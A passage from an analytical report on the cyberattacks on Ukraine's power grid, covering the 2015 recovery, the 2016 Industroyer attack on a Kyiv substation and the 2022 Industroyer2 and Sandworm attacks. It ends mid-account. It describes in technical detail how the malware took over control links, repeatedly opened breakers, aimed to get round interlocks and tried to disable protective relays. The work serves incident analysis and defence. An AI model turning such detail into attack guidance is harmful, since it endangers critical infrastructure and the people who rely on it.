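Readings from particular mornings that winter give similar results. The figures for each type of power station in Interfax-Ukraine's *Coal stocks at Ukraine's TPPs 1.7% up over week* add up to 23.7 gigawatts on 4 January 2016, and the lost load equals 0.55 percent of that total. It equals 0.66 percent of the 19.8 gigawatts of consumption that Interfax-Ukraine reported on 15 February. The national system was also under little strain. According to UNIAN, the acting head of Ukrenergo, the national transmission company, told reporters that the weather was unusually warm and the country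 had more nuclear generation than it needed.

Customer-hours, the number of customers multiplied by the hours they spend without power, take account of both size and duration:

| Assumption | Calculation | Customer-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone loses power for three hours | 225,000 × 3 | 675,000 |
| Everyone loses power for six hours | 225,000 × 6 | 1,350,000 |
| Kyivoblenergo's customers wait until 6:56 p.m., all others six hours | 80,000 × 3.43 + 145,000 × 6 | about 1,145,000 |

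The last row is a more realistic upper limit because it uses Kyivoblenergo's own figures for customers and restoration time. The actual total was probably lower, since crews restored the substations one after another and many customers would have regained power before the end.

The published figures for lost power and undelivered energy are harder to reconcile. A loss of 130 megawatts comes to 390 megawatt-hours over three hours and 780 over six. Ukraine's energy ministry put the undelivered electricity at no more than 73 megawatt-hours, or about 0.015 percent of a day's national consumption. A 130-megawatt loss would reach that total in 34 minutes. Either much of the load came back far sooner than the restoration times suggest, or one of the two figures is wrong. If most outages were that short, the customer-hours above would also be too high.

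E-ISAC and SANS rated the effect on the power system as low, and that rating holds with either figure. They thought the companies themselves would rate the attack as far more serious. This is easy to believe for Kyivoblenergo, since SANS notes that the company's 80,000 customers who lost power made up a significant portion of its residential load.

### Months without remote control

The companies took much longer to recover than to restore their customers' power. On 7 March 2016, ICS-CERT reported that all three were still operating under constraints. Idaho National Laboratory writes that more than two months after the attack, the companies were still running their substations by hand and couldn't operate the breakers remotely.

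The ruined converters caused part of the delay. A company can rebuild a wiped computer in its own office, but it has to obtain a new converter and install it at the substation. The companies also had to decide when to trust their networks again, which Sobczak and Behr give as the reason for the months of manual operation. The intruders had used valid accounts, so removing the known malware wouldn't have shown that they were gone. Michael Assante of SANS asked how a utility in this position could know that no other malware remained hidden in its systems.

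In January 2016 energy companies in Ukraine received another round of malicious emails, this time made to look as if they came from Ukrenergo and carrying a different trojan. The security specialist Vlad Styran told Sobczak and Behr that the imitation was "perfect" and that the senders had either worked hard on it or had help from an insider. The emails did not lead to another blackout.

Manual operation for months is expensive. Staffing 50 substations around the clock would take at least 200 people, four for each. A company can manage with fewer if it sends crews only when needed, but then routine switching and the response to ordinary faults are slower. SANS warned that running a grid without a central dispatch system carries its own risks.

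### Whether a more automated grid would recover more slowly

Some in the United States saw the quick recovery as an argument for old equipment. E&E News reported that the Ukrainian substations still had Soviet-era manual controls, which allowed crews to restore power within six hours. SANS had already suggested in January 2016 that utilities more reliant on automation might not be able to restore large parts of their systems this way. ICS-CERT wrote in March that US infrastructure generally relies more on automation and therefore needs a comprehensive plan for such an attack.

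After the companies lost remote control, their crews closed the breakers by hand and restored power within hours. It is less clear how much the equipment helped. E&E News emphasises the manual controls, while ICS-CERT emphasises the companies' experience with manual operation. A utility could keep hand controls at every substation and still have too few people who know how to use them.

In *The Case for Simplicity in Energy Infrastructure*, published before the attack, Assante, Tim Roxey and Andy Bochman proposed that utilities go back to hiring a few people to work on site at the most important parts of the grid, or install controls there that nobody can reach from outside. One of them remembered a worker called Fred, who used to sleep at the substation and would change a setting when told to.

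The claim that more automated grids would recover more slowly has much weaker support. It is a forecast by people who know the industry, and neither SANS nor ICS-CERT supports it with a measured recovery time from an automated grid after a comparable attack. Tom Fanning, the chief executive of the US utility Southern Company, was more optimistic, saying the industry could still operate manually because it had done so before, though the people who did that work may have retired.

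The forecast does make sense if automation has left a utility with fewer trained crews. Ukrenergo needed an hour and a quarter to restore one substation by hand in December 2016, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Overnight loss of power in parts of Kyiv city, region* (2016). If a crew needed that long for each substation, including the drive, it could restore four in the five hours from 4:30 to 9:30 p.m., so 13 crews would be enough for 50 substations. Seven crews would need about ten hours.

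Longer drives would slow restoration by hand, as would having fewer crews. Marty Edwards, the director of ICS-CERT, told E&E News that a company with staff in one small region can maintain some manual control more easily than a company spread across several states. He said a large utility with old equipment could also recover slowly.

The Ukrainian companies are also an awkward example of the benefits of old technology, because the attack depended on their remote switching. The crews had advantages unrelated to the age of the controls, including undamaged transformers, a live transmission network to reconnect to, and mild weather.

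Some people in the industry objected to returning to manual operation. Cris Thomas of the security company Tenable called it "a step backward" to pursue this at the expense of cyberdefences, and wanted utilities to focus on better patches and secure code. Eric Spiegel, the head of Siemens USA, argued that a smarter grid helps prevent blackouts, but conceded that it gives attackers more ways in. His company sells grid equipment, so he had a commercial interest in the question. He has a point about ordinary faults, where remote control speeds up repairs, but after an attack like the one in Ukraine, that advantage depends on whether the remote controls still work.

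Kessler also expects modernisation to reduce the risk by adding rooftop solar panels, batteries and microgrids (local grids that can disconnect from the main one and run on their own), which would make it harder for an attacker to cause a widespread, cascading blackout. This is reasonable as an argument about how far a blackout spreads, but the 2015 blackout in Ukraine didn't cascade. The argument would apply to recovery time only if customers cut off by an open breaker had their own supply while they waited for a crew.

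In January 2016 the US energy regulator FERC and NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, published a joint review of nine US utilities. E&E News reported that all nine had detailed plans for recovering from a widespread blackout, but that the reviewers still wrote 102 pages on ways to strengthen them. Such plans don't show how long a utility's crews would take to reach dozens of substations and operate the switches by hand with SCADA down and the phones out.

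## December 2016: malware operates a transmission substation in Kyiv

On 17 December 2016, almost a year after the attack on the oblenergos, part of Kyiv lost power for about an hour. The intruders had copied malware onto computers in the control network of Ukrenergo, which runs Ukraine's transmission network, and the malware sent commands that opened breakers at a single substation. In the 2015 attack, the intruders had instead taken over dispatchers' mice to open breakers.

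The malware became public in June 2017. The Slovak security company ESET called it Industroyer. Dragos, which had about four days to check ESET's findings before publication, called it CrashOverride. ESET's report, *WIN32/INDUSTROYER* (Cherepanov, 2017), describes what each part of the malware does. *Anatomy of an Attack* (Slowik, 2018) gives the fullest account of the break-in. Slowik, a Dragos researcher, had logs and forensic data that the earlier analysts lacked.

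### Sixteen days in the control network

The intruders had established themselves in Ukrenergo's office network by October 2016 at the latest, according to Slowik. Nobody has shown how they got in, but Slowik thinks a phishing campaign may have given them access as early as January, weeks after the 2015 blackout. Haji writes in *Industroyer*, an entry in an online reference work on cyber law, that they got in through a flaw in protective relays, but this doesn't fit the logs. The intruders had a tool that exploited such a flaw, but they used it at the very end, against devices inside the substation.

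How the intruders got from the office network to the control network is also poorly documented. Slowik's best guess is that they collected passwords on office computers and then logged in with them, much as in 2015. The first useful log entries date from 1 December. At 1:28 a.m. (the time zone is unknown), somebody created two accounts, "admin" and "система" ("system"), on a machine connected to both networks. By 1:29 the intruders had given the accounts extra privileges and switched off the machine's event log. Slowik infers that they used a script, because a person clicking through menus could hardly have worked that fast.

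The intruders left little trace of activity over the next eleven days. On 12 December they turned to a group of database servers. A database server in a control network can serve as a historian, which stores past readings from the grid and has to exchange data with much of the network. Whoever controls a historian can therefore reach many other machines, including some that communicate directly with grid equipment.

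The intruders spent about two hours looking around and testing connections. Then they used a script to try one administrator's password on more than 100 machines, each specified by name. The intruders must have already known the names, which suggests that they had surveyed the network between 1 and 12 December, although Slowik had no logs to confirm this.

The intruders continued surveying until 15 December. On about the 16th they began placing Industroyer on the servers, and on the 17th they copied it from there to the computers that would carry out the attack. They chose a switching module for each computer based on the equipment that computer could reach. The malware ran as a Windows service, a background program that starts with the computer, and did nothing until a set time. Slowik suggests that the timer let the intruders coordinate several machines.

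Before that last step, the attackers used hardly any malware. They ran commands through a standard feature of the database software, used Windows' own administration tools, and stole passwords with a well-known program whose source code is public. Slowik writes that even a junior penetration tester, someone companies pay to break into their networks as a test, would recognise the methods.

In the logs Slowik studied, the intruders deployed and started Industroyer's switching modules with stolen logins and ordinary system commands. Investigators found the malware's custom backdoor on Ukrenergo's machines, but the logs showed no sign that the intruders needed it. Cherepanov treats that backdoor as the core of Industroyer, through which the attackers controlled everything else. Slowik's account is the better guide to what happened at Ukrenergo, because Cherepanov worked mainly from the malware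 itself, which shows what a program can do but not whether anyone used it.

The blackout came sixteen days after the new accounts were created. The 2015 intruders had been in the oblenergos' networks for at least six months, including their time in the office networks. Measured on the same basis, the 2016 intrusion lasted at least two months and perhaps almost a year.

### An hour without power

The attack hit the Pivnichna ("northern") substation. According to lecture notes from LMU (2026), it cut about 200 megawatts of load, a fifth of Kyiv's consumption at that hour of the night, and the outage lasted one hour.

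Some accounts describe the outage as affecting a fifth of Kyiv's people rather than a fifth of its electricity consumption. *Ukraine blackouts caused by malware attacks warn against evolving cybersecurity threats* (2024), a UC Santa Cruz news item, reports that one-fifth of the city's citizens lost power. The two fractions would match only if the customers supplied by Pivnichna used electricity at the city's average rate. In June 2017 Dragos listed the number of affected customers as unspecified, so the share of consumption is the safer figure.

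The Kyiv transmission substation was carrying 200 megawatts, more than the oblenergos lost in 2015, when intruders operated breakers at more than 50 substations to cut off a little over 130 megawatts. Transmission substations feed many distribution substations, so an attacker needs fewer of them. But the Kyiv blackout was much shorter, and SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage* calls it the less severe of the two for that reason. Interfax-Ukraine reported that it lasted an hour and a quarter, so customers missed at most 250 megawatt-hours. The 2015 restoration times imply a loss of 390 to 780 megawatt-hours, though the Ukrainian energy ministry's own total of 73 megawatt-hours for the 2015 attack would make 2016 the larger event.

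Sources differ slightly on when the power failed. WIRED's *How an Entire Nation Became Russia's Test Lab for Cyberwar* (2017) says it went out at exactly midnight on a Saturday night, while Oleksii Yasinsky, a Ukrainian security researcher, was watching a film at home with his family. *New clues show how Russia's grid hackers aimed for physical destruction* (Greenberg, 2019) says "just before midnight". It also says the hackers planted the malware two days before Christmas, which would be after the blackout and is presumably a slip for the date of the 2015 attack.

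One recovered copy of the launcher, the part of Industroyer that waits and then starts the attack, had a start time of 22:27 UTC on 17 December. That was 00:27 on the 18th in Kyiv, roughly half an hour after the power went out.

| Kyiv time | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Just before midnight, or midnight | The power fails | Greenberg; WIRED |
| 00:27 | The recovered launcher starts its switching module | Slowik's time, converted |
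| About 1:00 to 1:15 | Ukrenergo has restored power | An hour in Greenberg; an hour and a quarter in Interfax-Ukraine |
| 1:27 or 2:27 | The wiper starts | Cherepanov's delay of one or two hours, added to 00:27 |

Slowik describes the first attack as timed for around midnight and doesn't discuss the gap, which has several possible explanations. The intruders put the malware on several computers, and a different copy, which nobody recovered, may have started earlier. They may have started a module by hand, since two of the four could run without the launcher. A computer's clock could also have been wrong. A simple time zone error doesn't explain the gap, because 22:27 local time would be an hour and a half too early.

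Dragos also found signs that two of the parts it examined, a switching module and the wiper, were built just after 2:30 a.m. on 18 December, in an unknown time zone. The blackout began at midnight in Kyiv, so they could have been built before it only if the programmer's clock was at least two and a half hours ahead of Kyiv's, whereas Moscow's is only one hour ahead. Perhaps the clock was wrong, or the attackers built these copies after the blackout for later use.

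None of this gives much reason to doubt that Industroyer caused the blackout. It was on Ukrenergo's computers, it was able to open the breakers, and its timer was set for the night of the blackout. The first reports, published together in June 2017, expressed different levels of certainty. Cherepanov wrote that the link was not confirmed, ESET's news site WeLiveSecurity (2017) called it highly probable, and Dragos had high confidence in it. But if the recovered launcher started at 00:27, it didn't begin the blackout, and the published evidence doesn't identify the copy that did.

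### How Industroyer worked

Industroyer is a set of programs. Its launcher waits until a set time, runs one switching module, and starts a countdown to running the wiper. Each switching module uses a different industrial protocol, but all of them go through roughly the same steps. Salazar and colleagues worked out these steps by running the modules.

A module first finds its targets. In the older protocols, a command identifies a breaker only by a number that the utility's engineers assigned, and IEC 104 has no specific request that makes an RTU list its breakers. The attackers had to learn the numbers in advance or have the module try a range of numbers and record which ones produced a switch's response. The newer protocols let other modules request a list of what the equipment contains.

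Industroyer's module then shuts down the legitimate program on the control-room computer that normally communicates with the RTU. Otherwise, a dispatcher could use that program to reverse each malicious command. On a serial line, which carries one connection at a time, the module also takes over the port and holds other ports open so that no other program on the computer can use them. The dispatcher loses control and view of the equipment on that link before any breaker has moved.

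With the line free, the module connects to the equipment in place of the legitimate software. It needs no password, because the protocols generally do not check who is sending. In the tests by Salazar and colleagues, the IEC 104 module skipped the opening exchange that a control system normally goes through and ignored the RTU's replies, including error messages.

The malware then sends switching commands repeatedly, so if a dispatcher at another console closes a breaker, the next malicious command opens it again a moment later. In the tests, the IEC 104 module sent about two commands a second and would have continued for as long as the program ran. Attackers could set it to hold some breakers open and switch others back and forth. To stop it, the staff would have to find and disconnect the infected computer, or break the link and work the equipment by hand.

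The wiper runs an hour or two after the launcher begins its attack. It damages the settings that Windows needs to start, deletes files and then crashes the computer, which the utility normally uses to reach the affected equipment. KillDisk did similar damage in 2015, but Industroyer's wiper also searches for files that describe how a substation's devices are set up and work together. Without backups kept elsewhere, engineers would have to recreate these files before they could restore remote control.

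### From the control room or from inside the substation

The four modules let the attackers work from a control room, where they could reach many substations over the same links the dispatchers used. They could also work from inside a substation, skipping the RTU and addressing the small controllers that operate the breakers.

| Module's protocol | Where it runs | What it can reach | How it finds targets |
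|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 101 | A control-room computer with a serial line | The RTU at the far end of the line | A list prepared by the attackers |
| IEC 104 | A computer on the control-room network | RTUs at several substations at once | A list prepared by the attackers |
| IEC 61850 | A computer inside a substation | Controllers on the substation's local network | A list, or a search of the network |
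| OPC Data Access | A Windows computer with OPC software | Breakers which that software can operate | A search of the computer itself |

IEC 61850 is a family of standards for communication inside substations. Devices describe themselves in a common vocabulary, so a controller from one maker can work with a console from another. This also allows malware to query a device to find out which of its functions operate switches. OPC is a translation layer that gives Windows programs one way to read and command equipment that uses many different protocols, so the malware's OPC module can leave the actual protocol to the utility's own software.

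It is not clear which of the four modules opened the breakers at Pivnichna. Slowik recovered scripts for distributing the IEC 101 and IEC 104 modules, along with versions of the other two. But each module's instructions were in separate files, and Salazar and colleagues point out that without those files nobody can tell which breakers the attackers chose or what pattern of commands they used. Dragos thought the attackers had not used all of the malware's functions.

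Another module was set to run at 8:30 a.m. Kyiv time on 20 December, after the power had come back. It combined the IEC 61850 and OPC attacks. Slowik found that the attackers had built it before the first outage, so it was part of the original plan. He suggests that combining the attacks might have been a way around a safety interlock. Some switches in a substation cannot safely interrupt a current, and the interlock prevents them from opening until the breaker beside them is open. A program that commands both kinds of device could open the breaker first and then the switch. No published account used here mentions a second outage on 20 December.

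### Software in place of hands

In 2015 the attackers opened each oblenergo breaker by finding it on a diagram and clicking. Lee and Conway write in *Ten Years After Ukraine's Power Grid Cyberattack* that in the 2016 attack, the attackers could do in 45 seconds what had taken 20 people 45 minutes by hand. Lee runs Dragos and Conway teaches at SANS, and both helped investigate the 2015 attack.

In 2016 the malware switched a single substation in forty-five seconds, about the same pace as the attackers of 2015, who got through nearly one substation a minute. The malware mainly reduces the number of people an attack needs. One person can start it on ten computers as easily as on one, whereas in 2015 each additional control room needed another attacker. Dragos wrote in 2017 that attackers could use the malware at multiple sites at the same time, but expected this to cause outages of hours or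 perhaps a few days, not weeks.

Automation also removed the need for a live connection during the attack. In 2015 the intruders depended on remote access throughout, and one company saved a substation by cutting that access in time. Industroyer was already on machines inside the network, so cutting the VPN at midnight would not have stopped it. Salazar and colleagues note that it could in principle work in a network with no outside connection, if someone first got it inside.

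The dispatchers also had less to see than in 2015, when the oblenergos' staff watched a cursor move and could at least work out which account the intruders were using. An operator at Ukrenergo would have seen only the breaker's position change, and a console whose connection the malware had taken over would not have shown even that.

The software replaced only a small part of the work, though. People still had to get into Ukrenergo's network, steal passwords, find the right computers and learn how each was connected to the substation. Others had to write the modules. Cherepanov thought it very unlikely that anybody could have written and tested them without access to the same specialised equipment. Salazar and colleagues found fixed values in one module which suggest that the programmers had recorded traffic from a working substation and copied commands from it.

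Handing the switching to a program also made mistakes harder to correct. A person at a console who opens the wrong breaker can see the error and try again, but Industroyer's programmers had to get everything right in advance. At least one part of the attack failed because they made a mistake.

### Running the malware in a sandbox

Until 2024, most of what analysts knew about Industroyer came from reading its code. Salazar and colleagues wanted to watch it operate. Security companies routinely observe ordinary malware by running it in a sandbox, an isolated computer where it can do no harm. Industroyer does little of interest in an ordinary sandbox because it has no substations to communicate with.

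The researchers looked at nine existing test systems for power grids. None supported more than two of the four protocols, so they built their own. One virtual computer runs the malware, and a second simulates a network of RTUs, controllers and breakers that respond in the right protocols and change state when they receive a command. Only a private link connects the two computers, and the researchers record every message on it. They could present the malware with either a control room linked to distant substations or the local network inside a substation.

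The recordings showed that the programmers had adapted each module to the kind of connection it would use. The serial-line module was the slowest because serial lines carry little data. The IEC 61850 module, meant for a fast local network, was the fastest, and sent each switch 36 commands alternating between open and close. Salazar and colleagues suspect that this rapid switching was meant to wear out or damage the equipment as well as cut the power. There is no evidence that the attackers ran this module against a live breaker in Kyiv.

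The tests also showed that the module was carelessly written. The IEC 61850 standard defines five ways a device may accept control, and the module violated the standard by handling four of them identically. It misread some values for a switch's position. A strict device would have rejected some of its messages. Salazar and colleagues conclude that Industroyer's success may have depended on how tolerant the victim's equipment was.

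### Success on one maker's equipment, failure on another's

The researchers then connected the IEC 61850 module to real controllers from Siemens and ABB, the kind of commercial device that utilities install to protect and operate breakers.

The malware mostly failed against the Siemens devices. With an older model in normal operation, it ran its attack but sent its commands as tests, and the physical state of the system did not change. When the researchers put the same model into testing mode, the malware could not interpret the device's description of itself and never launched the attack. With a newer model, it failed at that stage every time. It requested the device's list of components, received the list, and then sent a follow-up request with the name left blank.

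The ABB device, in testing mode, carried out the malware's commands, which changed the position of the breaker and the isolator, a switch that separates equipment from the grid so that people can work on it safely. Earlier reports had not mentioned that the malware could move isolators. The researchers got the same results when they repeated the trials on simulated copies of the devices, which suggests that the outcome depended on the self-descriptions built into each manufacturer's devices and not on a quirk of a particular unit.

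Salazar and colleagues conclude that the programmers had built the module for ABB equipment and had tried it only on what they knew the victim used. This agrees with WeLiveSecurity's observation that the wiper and one of the switching modules were tailored to ABB products. The paper doesn't decide between two explanations for the odd role of testing mode. Either the attackers had set the malware up for devices in their own laboratory and never changed it, or they knew that somebody at the substation had left a device in testing mode.

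These results fit poorly with the warnings of 2017. Dragos had described Industroyer as vendor-independent and ready for immediate reuse in Europe and parts of the Middle East and Asia. It expected that adding a small DNP3 module would make the malware effective in North America too. Dragos had a point about the method, since the malware exploits no flaw in ABB's switching equipment and uses the protocols as their designers intended. But two manufacturers can follow the same standard and still describe a breaker differently enough to make a badly written program fail.

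How reusable Industroyer was therefore depends on the module. The tests on real devices covered only IEC 61850. The IEC 101 and IEC 104 modules may well carry over to other utilities more easily, because they work with numbered switches and don't have to interpret a manufacturer's description. Someone would still have to find the numbers for each new site. Other parts would not have worked elsewhere without changes. Every copy of the backdoor that Cherepanov examined was set to communicate through one particular machine inside one organisation's network. Lee and Conway now say that the attackers could have extended the attack to every transmission substation in the world "running that equipment", a condition that greatly narrows the claim.

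The researchers tested only a handful of devices. They report success on the ABB device only in testing mode, so the result doesn't establish that the malware would have moved a breaker on an ABB controller in normal service. They also had no copy of the instructions that the attackers used in Kyiv.

### Whether the blackout was only a first step

The blackout was puzzlingly small for such an elaborate tool, a contrast ESET remarked on in 2017. Dragos thought Kyiv might have been a trial of the malware on a real grid. In a 2019 paper that Greenberg and SecurityWeek reported on, Slowik proposed instead that the attackers meant the blackout to provoke a response from Ukrenergo that would do the lasting damage.

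The argument depends on a part of Industroyer that had attracted less attention, a tool for disabling protective relays. The tool exploited a flaw in a line of Siemens relays. Siemens had released a fix for the flaw in 2015. A relay that received the tool's message would stop working until someone restarted it by hand. Greenberg reports that the attackers aimed the tool at four relays in the substation.

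In Slowik's reconstruction, the attackers first opened the breakers and cut the power. Later the wiper disabled the substation's computers, so the staff could no longer see the state of the equipment. The attackers then sent the messages to the relays. Ukrenergo's engineers, under pressure to restore power, would have gone to the substation and closed the breakers by hand, as the oblenergos' crews had done a year earlier. They would have had no working screens and no sign that the relays had stopped.

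A disabled relay is dangerous only if too much current flows when a breaker closes, because of a short circuit or an overloaded line. A working relay would trip the breaker almost at once. Without it, the current continues until another safeguard stops it or the equipment fails. Sergio Caltagirone, then Dragos's head of threat intelligence, told Greenberg, "It's the response that ultimately harms you." A burnt-out transformer can take months to replace, and a transformer fire could injure or kill people nearby.

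The relay step failed because of a programming error. Computers differ in the order in which they store the parts of a network address, and a program has to convert between the two orders. The tool's programmers left out the conversion, so it sent its messages to the relays' addresses with the parts reversed, where there were no relays. Because the addresses were fixed inside the program, an attacker who noticed the problem that night couldn't correct it by supplying a new list. Slowik had already explained the mistake in 2018. Greenberg's article mentions only a likely configuration mistake that Dragos couldn't fully explain.

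Part of this is backed by solid evidence. The attackers used a tool that had been given the addresses of particular relays. Disabling a relay doesn't cut anyone's power, so they must have wanted the tool for something other than the blackout. Dragos regards this attempt on the relays as the main difference from 2015, when the attackers went after computers and communications. The sequence also makes sense as a trap, because attackers who had followed the news from 2015 would have expected a utility that had lost its control screens to send crews.

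But the same evidence allows a milder reading, which Slowik had given a year earlier. In his 2018 paper, he discusses the relay tool under the heading of impeding recovery. He explains that the relays also help with communication and remote control, so disabling them would make it harder for operators to command the substation. On that reading, the tool was another way to prolong the blackout, like the corrupted converters of 2015. The facts about the tool barely changed between the two papers, but in 2019 Slowik added an interpretation of the order in which the attackers used it.

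The timing does not fit the trap well. Ukrenergo restored power after about an hour, but the wiper was due one or two hours after the switching began, and the relay attack came after the wiper. The crews would probably have closed most or all of the breakers while the relays were still working. Greenberg accounts for this by suggesting that the operators may have been faster than the attackers expected. If so, the attackers misjudged the recovery time, on which their plan depended. A plan based on the oblenergos' recovery in 2015, which took three to six hours, would have left plenty of time for the relay attack.

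Even a perfectly timed attack might have caused no damage. Reconnecting undamaged equipment doesn't normally cause a short circuit, and nothing else in the recovered malware was certain to create one at the right moment. Dragos cautioned, according to Greenberg and SecurityWeek, that other safeguards, such as backup relays, might have protected the substation. Dragos did not fully know what protection Ukrenergo had in place and could not say how the attack would have ended.

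People who take the destructive reading seriously often cite a 2007 test at Idaho National Laboratory, in which engineers wrecked a 27-ton diesel generator by sending commands to its protective relay. Mike Assante, who led the test, told WIRED in 2017 that the relay tool was "definitely a big deal". The test proved that digital commands can destroy heavy electrical machinery, but the engineers strained the generator directly by switching it, whereas the tool in Kyiv would have removed a safeguard and left the harmful event to chance or to the repair crew.

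The module set for 20 December is also hard to explain if the attackers expected to wreck the substation on the night of the 17th. They would have had less use for another switching attack three days later, unless it was meant for a different site or as a backup. It would have been clearly useful if they wanted a series of blackouts or trials.

Dragos also claimed, SecurityWeek reports, that the attackers tried to disrupt hundreds of control systems at Ukrenergo but succeeded with far fewer than they intended. Dragos wrote that if everything had worked, the blackout would have been more widespread than in 2015 and might have lasted months or longer. In 2017 it had expected hours or days. The longer estimate assumes physical damage to transmission equipment, so it is only as strong as the evidence that the attack would have caused such damage. It is easier to accept that the attackers wanted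 a bigger blackout than they got, since this requires only that they meant to use the access they had spent December preparing.

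## 2022: two wartime attempts on Ukraine's grid

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and over the next eight months Sandworm tried at least twice to open breakers in Ukraine's grid by remote command. In April it used a rebuilt version of Industroyer, the malware from the 2016 attack, but defenders stopped it with little or no loss of power. In October it caused an outage by making a utility's own control software send the commands, as the 2015 intruders had done through the dispatchers' consoles.

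Such attacks were a tiny part of the hacking Ukraine faced that year. Ukraine's cyber agency, the State Service of Special Communications and Information Protection (SSSCIP), runs the government's computer emergency team, CERT-UA. According to SSSCIP's *Russia's Cyber Tactics* (2023), the team handled 2,194 incidents in 2022 and rated 1,148 of them critical or high-level.

### Industroyer2

The April target was a regional energy company that the authorities have not named. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the intruders had access to the company's office network by 17 February, a week before the invasion. It is not known how they got in or how they crossed to the control network. ESET's *Industroyer2* (2022), based on the security firm's work with CERT-UA during the incident, reports that the attackers built the new malware on 23 March and set it to run on 8 April.

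ESET has high confidence that the attackers built Industroyer2 from the same source code as Industroyer's IEC 104 module, which commands RTUs over an internet-style network. Industroyer2 lacked the other three switching modules. Salazar and colleagues ran both programs in the same sandbox and found that they behaved quite differently.

| | Industroyer's IEC 104 module (2016) | Industroyer2 (2022) |
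|---|---|---|
| List of targets | In a separate file | Written into the program |
| Start of the connection | Skips the usual opening exchange | First asks the RTU what it has, as a control room would |
| The RTU's replies | Ignores them | Checks each one |
| Pace | About two commands a second | About one every five seconds |
| End | Continues until someone stops it | Works through its list once and closes the connection |

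Most of these changes made the malware less likely to fail on a strict RTU and harder for a monitoring system to notice. Salazar and colleagues think a utility would have to consider what the commands mean, and why anyone would operate so many breakers in several substations at once, to catch it.

The fixed list of targets is harder to explain, because the attackers had to rebuild the program for every new victim. ESET doubts that this bothered them, since they had used the malware only twice in five years. Salazar and colleagues guess that the war rushed the attackers, and suggest that they may also have wanted to keep the rest of their tools from investigators, who were sure to recover whatever was used. Both explanations are plausible, and the single protocol fits either. After seven weeks in the network, the attackers knew which protocol the company used and didn't need the other three.

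This method was slower, and its effects were easier to reverse. The largest target in the copy that Salazar and colleagues studied had 44 breakers, which would take about 220 seconds at one command every five seconds. The malware would then have finished, so any breaker that a dispatcher closed afterwards would have stayed closed, unlike in 2016.

The attackers therefore had to keep the dispatchers from closing any breakers. Before connecting to the RTUs, Industroyer2 shut down the company's communication program and renamed it so that it couldn't restart automatically. Separate wipers were meant to disable the other computers in the control room. One, CaddyWiper, erased Windows computers. A worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, carried two others to computers running Linux and Solaris. It logged in to each machine with a list of passwords, which ESET believes the attackers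 had obtained beforehand. The Solaris wiper deleted databases first, and ESET thinks the company's control applications very likely depended on them.

ESET gives the timetable in universal time, three hours behind Ukrainian time. In local time, the attackers released the wipers at 5:58 p.m. and at 6:02 scheduled Industroyer2 to run at 7:10. CaddyWiper was due to erase the same computer at 7:20. Idaho National Laboratory puts each of these steps two hours earlier and calls its times local, which looks like a conversion error. Ukrainian officials told reporters that the disruption was due at 4:58, according to SC Media's *‘The criminals are guided by the Russian Federation’*. ESET's times fit best with CERT-UA's statement, quoted by RFE/RL, that the attackers had planned the disconnection for Friday evening.

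### How many substations

The number of targets differs between two copies of the malware. ESET's copy contained the network addresses of eight devices. Salazar and colleagues found three addresses in theirs, leading to 16, 8 and 44 breakers respectively. The copies have different digital fingerprints, so both counts can be right, and the attackers may have built one version for each part of the network.

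Both counts are of addresses, and the number of substations is inferred from them. Salazar and colleagues presume that each of their three addresses belonged to an RTU in a different substation, and Idaho National Laboratory treats ESET's eight addresses as eight high-voltage substations. Both inferences are reasonable, since a substation often has one main RTU, but the authorities withheld the actual number for security reasons. Salazar and colleagues also give two slightly different accounts of the third target. In one, the malware opens 28 of the target's breakers and switches the other 16 open and then closed. In the other, it opens all 68 breakers at the three sites and then closes 28.

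### A warning the day before

Victor Zhora, SSSCIP's deputy head, told reporters that unnamed "partners" had told the Ukrainians about the intrusion the day before the attack was due. CyberScoop's *Russian hackers thwarted in attempt to take out electrical grid, Ukrainians say* adds that ESET and Microsoft helped with the response. The utility had not found the intruders itself in seven weeks. Deputy energy minister Farid Safarov said the government had sensors for detecting attacks on utilities, but some utilities' equipment was too old to accept them.

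WHDH's *Ukraine says potent Russian hack against power grid thwarted* reports that Zhora would not explain how the defenders defeated the attack. The warning can't have shut the intruders out immediately, because ESET's timeline shows they were still scheduling programs on the company's computers an hour before the planned blackout. Idaho National Laboratory thinks the company probably realised what was happening just before the malware was due to send its commands.

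The accounts disagree about whether the attack had any effect:

- An early CERT-UA report, which leaked to MIT Technology Review, said that the hackers had temporarily switched off nine substations. Zhora called it preliminary.
- Later that day, SSSCIP said that it knew of only one affected substation, with up to nine outgoing lines, and that one line might have been idle very briefly.
- The Times of Israel's *Ukraine says it thwarted ‘serious’ Russian hack against its power grid* reports that the malware disrupted one component of the SCADA system.
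- MITRE ATT&CK's *Industroyer2* (2023) states that defenders discovered the malware before its deployment and that it had no impact.

MITRE's version is the hardest to accept as worded, because ESET describes the malware as already installed on a computer and scheduled to run. SSSCIP's second statement may also explain the first report, if somebody misreported nine lines as nine substations. The agency had an obvious interest in playing down any success by the attackers, but a regional blackout in the early evening would have been hard to hide, so the effect was probably very small.

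The possible effect is even less certain. Safarov said that two million people would have lost power if the attackers had succeeded and "inflicted critical damage". CyberScoop reports that the targeted grid serves two million people, so his figure may simply be the number of people in the company's area. Nobody has published a calculation that derives the figure from the breakers on the malware's list, and Salazar and colleagues could not tell whether those breakers served lines, transformers, generators or customers. ESET was more careful and wrote only that the malware was meant to cut power in one region. Safarov's figure is best read as an upper limit for the number of people affected, with no estimate of how long the outage would have lasted.

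Officials also suggested two motives. Zhora thought the blackout was meant to support the coming Russian offensive in the Donbas and Kharkiv regions. Safarov connected it with Ukraine's move from the Russian electricity grid to the European one, which the war had brought forward.

### October 2022: the utility's own software

The second attack became public only in November 2023. Mandiant, a security company that is part of Google, had investigated it for the victim, another unnamed organisation, and described it in *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology* (Proska, Wolfram and colleagues, 2023).

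The earliest trace of the intruders is from June 2022, when they placed a hidden remote-control page on an internet-facing server. About a month later, they added a program that carried their traffic through an encrypted tunnel and restarted whenever the server did. They moved from the office network to a hypervisor, the software that lets one physical machine run several virtual computers. One of these ran the SCADA system for the organisation's substations. The Record's *Ukraine energy facility took unique Sandworm hit on day of missile strikes* cites a Ukrainian government report that blamed poor separation between the office and control networks.

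Someone who controls a hypervisor has roughly the powers of someone standing beside the physical computer. The intruders used the hypervisor to load a disc image, a file that behaves like a CD, into the SCADA computer's virtual drive. The computer was set to run any disc automatically, so a script on the disc started a utility that came with the control software and, as far as investigators can tell, gave it a list of switching commands.

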